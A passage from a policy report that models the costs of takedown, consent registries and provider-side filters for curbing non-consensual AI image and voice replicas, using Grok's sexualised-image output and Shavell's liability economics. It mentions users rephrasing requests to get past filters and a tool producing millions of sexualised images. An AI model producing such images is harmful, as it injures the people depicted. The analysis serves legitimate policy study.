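OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for live spoken conversation in a stock voice. Cloning a voice also takes a recording of the person, but each minute of speech after that probably costs about the same. A ten-minute scam call made with a comparable tool might therefore cost about 50 cents.

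Speed rarely limits how many replicas someone can make. Segmind's *GPT Image 2 Pricing*, a reseller's page, lists about 100 seconds for a picture from an OpenAI model, but a customer can send many requests at once. People who run an open-weight model at home pay only for electricity, and a graphics card drawing 300 watts for ten seconds uses roughly a hundredth of a cent's worth.

Cost was never much of an obstacle to faking a picture, so further price cuts will matter less than software that takes less skill to use. Price still limits video, since an hour of footage from Google's best model costs more than $1,400.

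### More replicas, and more tools

As replicas get cheaper to make, people make more of them with each tool. Someone who used to pay for a single fake can now ask for fifty and keep the best. More tools also end up outside any provider's control, because a model that once needed a data centre may soon run on a home computer, and opening another nudify site costs less.

Growth in replicas mainly strains takedown, because somebody has to find, report and review each one. It strains a filter on requests much less, because users pay a commercial tool for each extra request, which helps cover the cost of checking it.

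The growth in uncontrolled tools has the opposite effect. Filters and consent checks can only stop replicas made with tools that run them, but a host can take down a picture without knowing which tool made it.

### A simple cost model

Nobody appears to have compared the costs of the three regimes directly. This report uses its own model, and the inputs are assumptions unless the text names a source.

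| Regime | Total cost | What the letters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown on complaint | N × (f + r + v) | N replicas, each with a cost of finding (f), reporting (r) and review (v) |
| Consent in advance | P × e + R × c | P people enrolled at a cost of e each, and R requests checked at a cost of c each |
| Provider-side filtering | K × b + R × c | K providers that each spend b on a filter, and R requests checked at a cost of c each |

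The consent formula assumes a registry of permissions, so the fifteen-year-old who wants no replicas doesn't have to enrol.

Checking each request is cheap. Google charges $0.00012 to convert a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can compare or classify. That is less than half a percent of the lowest price it charges to generate a picture.

Many users sexualise a photograph through several small edits, so a better check would have a model read the whole conversation and look at both pictures. Companies bill for text and images in small units called tokens. If the check used 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, it would cost about $0.00085 on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, or 2.5% of the price of the picture.

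### Takedown at Grok's January pace

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. If people reported every image and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the host would need about 190 reviewers working at all times, or 570 people a day working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

Reviewing the day's 273,600 pictures would cost about $68,000 at $15 an hour, while making them would cost about $9,200 at Google's list price. If the price of a picture halved, people could make twice as many for the same money, and the cost of reviewing them would double.

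The people depicted would do even more work, and it would be unpaid. If finding and reporting each picture took ten minutes, they would spend 45,600 hours a day on it, as much as 5,700 people working full time.

Most of these complaints would never arrive, because some of the pictures showed invented people and many of the real people shown never knew about them. If people reported one picture in a hundred, six reviewers could handle all the complaints. Takedown costs a host little mainly because most fakes go unreported.

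A reviewer can see in a minute that a picture is a nude, but can seldom tell that quickly whether the person shown consented or whether the picture is satire. Rushing those judgments can also create legal trouble. Truong and colleagues recount that France's Constitutional Council struck down a law giving platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's decision.

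Consent in advance looks cheap by comparison. If enrolment cost $1 a person, enrolling a million people would cost $1 million, paid once. Reviewing pictures at 25 cents each would cost the same after 4 million pictures, or about 15 days at Grok's January pace.

### What a filter gets wrong

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 3% are prohibited, close to the share of abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues found on X. Its filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones.

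| | Requests | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 30,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 |
| Lawful | 970,000 | 9,700 | 960,300 |

About a quarter of the refusals are mistakes. The true share may be higher, since the software Fontana and colleagues used would have done worse on X.

The share of refusals that are mistakes rises as abuse becomes rarer. If only 0.3% of requests were prohibited, the same filter would let just 150 of those through, but 78% of its refusals would be mistakes. It would still turn away almost the same number of lawful users. Critics quoting the 78% and companies quoting the 150 would both be accurate.

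At Google's list price, a million pictures would bring in $33,600. The checks would cost $850, and refusals would lose the company about $1,300 in sales. Together that is about 6% of revenue, not counting the cost of building the filter. A large company could afford this, but might still prefer to keep the money if it were under no obligation.

The cost stays at about 6% however many requests arrive, but the number of fakes that get through grows with demand. If prohibited requests rose twentyfold, from 30,000 to 600,000, the same filter would miss 30,000 of them.

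### When the tool doesn't cooperate

Now suppose people try to make 100,000 unauthorised replicas, and only some of them use tools whose makers cooperate. The filter still misses 5%, and impostors get past the consent check 2% of the time. Takedown eventually removes 30% of the replicas, since many people never find the fakes of them and some hosts ignore complaints. Suppose also that anyone a tool refuses gives up.

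| Replicas left | 95% made on cooperating tools | 70% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown alone | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Filter alone | 9,750 | 33,500 | 62,000 |
| Consent check alone | 6,900 | 31,400 | 60,800 |
| Filter, then takedown | 6,825 | 23,450 | 43,400 |

Filters and consent checks do much better than takedown at 95% but only slightly better at 40%, where improving the technology would hardly help. Raising the filter's catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop another 3,800 replicas in the first column but only 1,600 in the last.

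A filter also leaves less work for takedown. At Grok's January pace, the number of reviewers needed would fall from 570 to about 56 with 95% cooperation, or to about 350 with 40%.

The table overstates how well takedown works, because people may see a replica before the host removes it. If removal prevented 60% of a replica's views, as it did after a one-day delay in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, and every replica would otherwise have drawn the same audience, removing 30% of replicas would prevent only 18% of the views.

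Nobody appears to have measured the share of replicas made on cooperating tools. That share depends on whether large providers choose to cooperate, as well as on the spread of open-weight models. A law that compels an unwilling provider to filter raises the share, and better models that people can run at home lower it.

### What would change the ranking

The most doubtful assumption is that refused users give up. Fontana and colleagues' data allows a rough test. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases on X, 669 appeared once, and the other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases. Suppose the 669 would give up if Grok refused them and the 170 would find another tool.

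If 56% of blocked requests moved elsewhere, the filter in the first column would leave about 60,000 replicas instead of 9,750, still fewer than under takedown. At 70% cooperation the two would leave roughly the same number, and at 40% takedown would leave fewer. This estimate is crude, partly because the study covered only a sample of Grok's replies, so some of the 669 probably made other requests. But small changes in how easily users can switch tools could matter more than large improvements in the filter.

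A filter that looks for nudity would catch almost none of the diet-pill videos, because the people in them are clothed, so its row would show nearly 100,000 of them at every level of cooperation. A consent check would work equally well on nudes and advertisements, because it depends only on who is in the picture.

The consent check beats the filter in the table only because it lets through 2% of impostors, while the filter misses 5%. If the consent check let through 10%, it would leave 14,500 replicas at 95% cooperation and do worse than the filter. If the check is only a box to tick, nearly every impostor gets through.

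If each fake appeared 20 times and software automatically matched the copies, people would need to review it only once, and about 29 reviewers could handle Grok's January output. Matching saves less work when generation is cheap, because an uploader can make a new version for three cents instead of reposting the old one.

Likeness matching would still recognise new versions, but only of people who had enrolled. Enrolling only the most famous people wouldn't be enough, because in Fontana and colleagues' data no named target appeared in more than 28 of the 1,526 confirmed conversations (under 2%).

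Takedown works much better if a few replicas get most of the views. If 1% of Grok's daily output drew 80% of the audience, six reviewers could check that 1%, though they would have to reach each picture before most of its viewers did. Checking the most-viewed replicas suits a fake advertisement that has to reach thousands of strangers to make money, but not a fake nude in a school group chat, which may have only thirty viewers who all know the girl in it.

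### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

Long before AI replicas existed, economists considered whether governments should regulate explosives, medicines and pollution with safety rules set beforehand or let injured people sue. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the classic account of when each works better. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) identifies four considerations. The last column shows how they apply to replicas.

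| Consideration | When lawsuits work better | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The party creating the risk understands it better than the regulator does | Mixed: providers know how often their filters fail, but regulators can test them |
| Ability to pay | That party can pay for all the harm | Large providers usually can, while classmates and small start-ups can't |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims usually sue | They rarely do |
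| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts have little to do | Harm is common, and automatic checks are cheap |

Shavell put the argument into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A party spends an amount x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. More care makes an accident less likely. Society does best when the party chooses x to minimise the total of care and expected harm:

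x + p(x) × h

A party that fears only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

If the chance that the victim sues is q and everything the party owns is worth y, the party acts as if a harm of h were only q × min(h, y).

If a fake nude does $50,000 of harm, a classmate with $2,000 in savings and a 5% chance of being sued would act as if the harm were $100. A large company could pay the full $50,000, but if only 2% of victims sued, it would act as if the harm were $1,000, so neither the classmate nor the company has much reason to be careful.

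In the model, a regulator can't see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Whether regulation or lawsuits work better depends on how much the chance of escaping payment weakens the threat of being sued.

In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single rule requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Lawsuits alone work better than that rule when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65%. The rule works better at $60,000 and 50%. Replica victims almost certainly sue far less than half the time, so the example supports setting rules in advance.

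Shavell mainly concludes that combining rules with lawsuits is generally best. When parties own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best rule drops to requiring $70 of care, because most parties take more care than that for fear of a lawsuit. When they own $60,000 and face a 50% chance, lawsuits add nothing to the rule. For replicas, this suggests a minimum filtering standard for every provider, plus a right to sue those that can pay. Suing a classmate who made a replica may still give the victim some justice, but it will prevent few fakes.

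The model fits a provider that has neglected its filter better than it fits someone who makes a fake nude on purpose. It also assumes that nobody can operate without meeting the standard. Shavell thought imperfect enforcement wouldn't essentially change the analysis. That is reasonable for hotels and dairies but less so for nudify sites, because the most harmful operators are the most likely to move abroad and ignore the rule, as in the 40% column.

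*The Deepfake Challenge*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours markets, warns that duties imposed on AI companies in advance are hard to write and could be onerous. It argues for penalties on users who spread harmful fakes instead. Minnesota's broad definition of intimate parts shows that such duties are indeed hard to write. But penalising users means pursuing the people who are hardest to identify and least able to pay.

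Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, make that objection to suing users and propose suing the makers of generators instead. They would use product liability, the law on defective goods, which American judges could extend without new legislation. A generator would be defective if it lacked basic safeguards, such as a way to trace each fake to the user who made it. The maker would also have to stop users from turning photographs of identifiable people into sexual images.

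They accept that determined users would get around these safeguards, but expect the extra effort, which they call friction, to deter the vast majority, who make fakes without much thought. The table of replicas left rests on the same assumption, which they don't measure either. They say that Section 230 doesn't protect generator companies, though American courts have yet to settle that.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the award. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a court could make a company hand over whatever it saved by skipping the safeguards. On the figures above, that is only about $2,100 per million pictures, and a company that expects few lawsuits would still save money by skipping the safeguards. Their alternative, taking all the profits from the unsafe product, would be a much stronger deterrent.

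Heavy liability could discourage companies from offering useful editors at all. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an activity benefits society more than the company behind it, a government may do well to set a safety standard and then reduce or remove liability for companies that meet it. For a likeness tool, an outside tester could check the filter, and a company whose filter passed could face smaller penalties for fakes that still get through. The tester would have to repeat the test regularly, since users keep finding new ways to phrase the same request.
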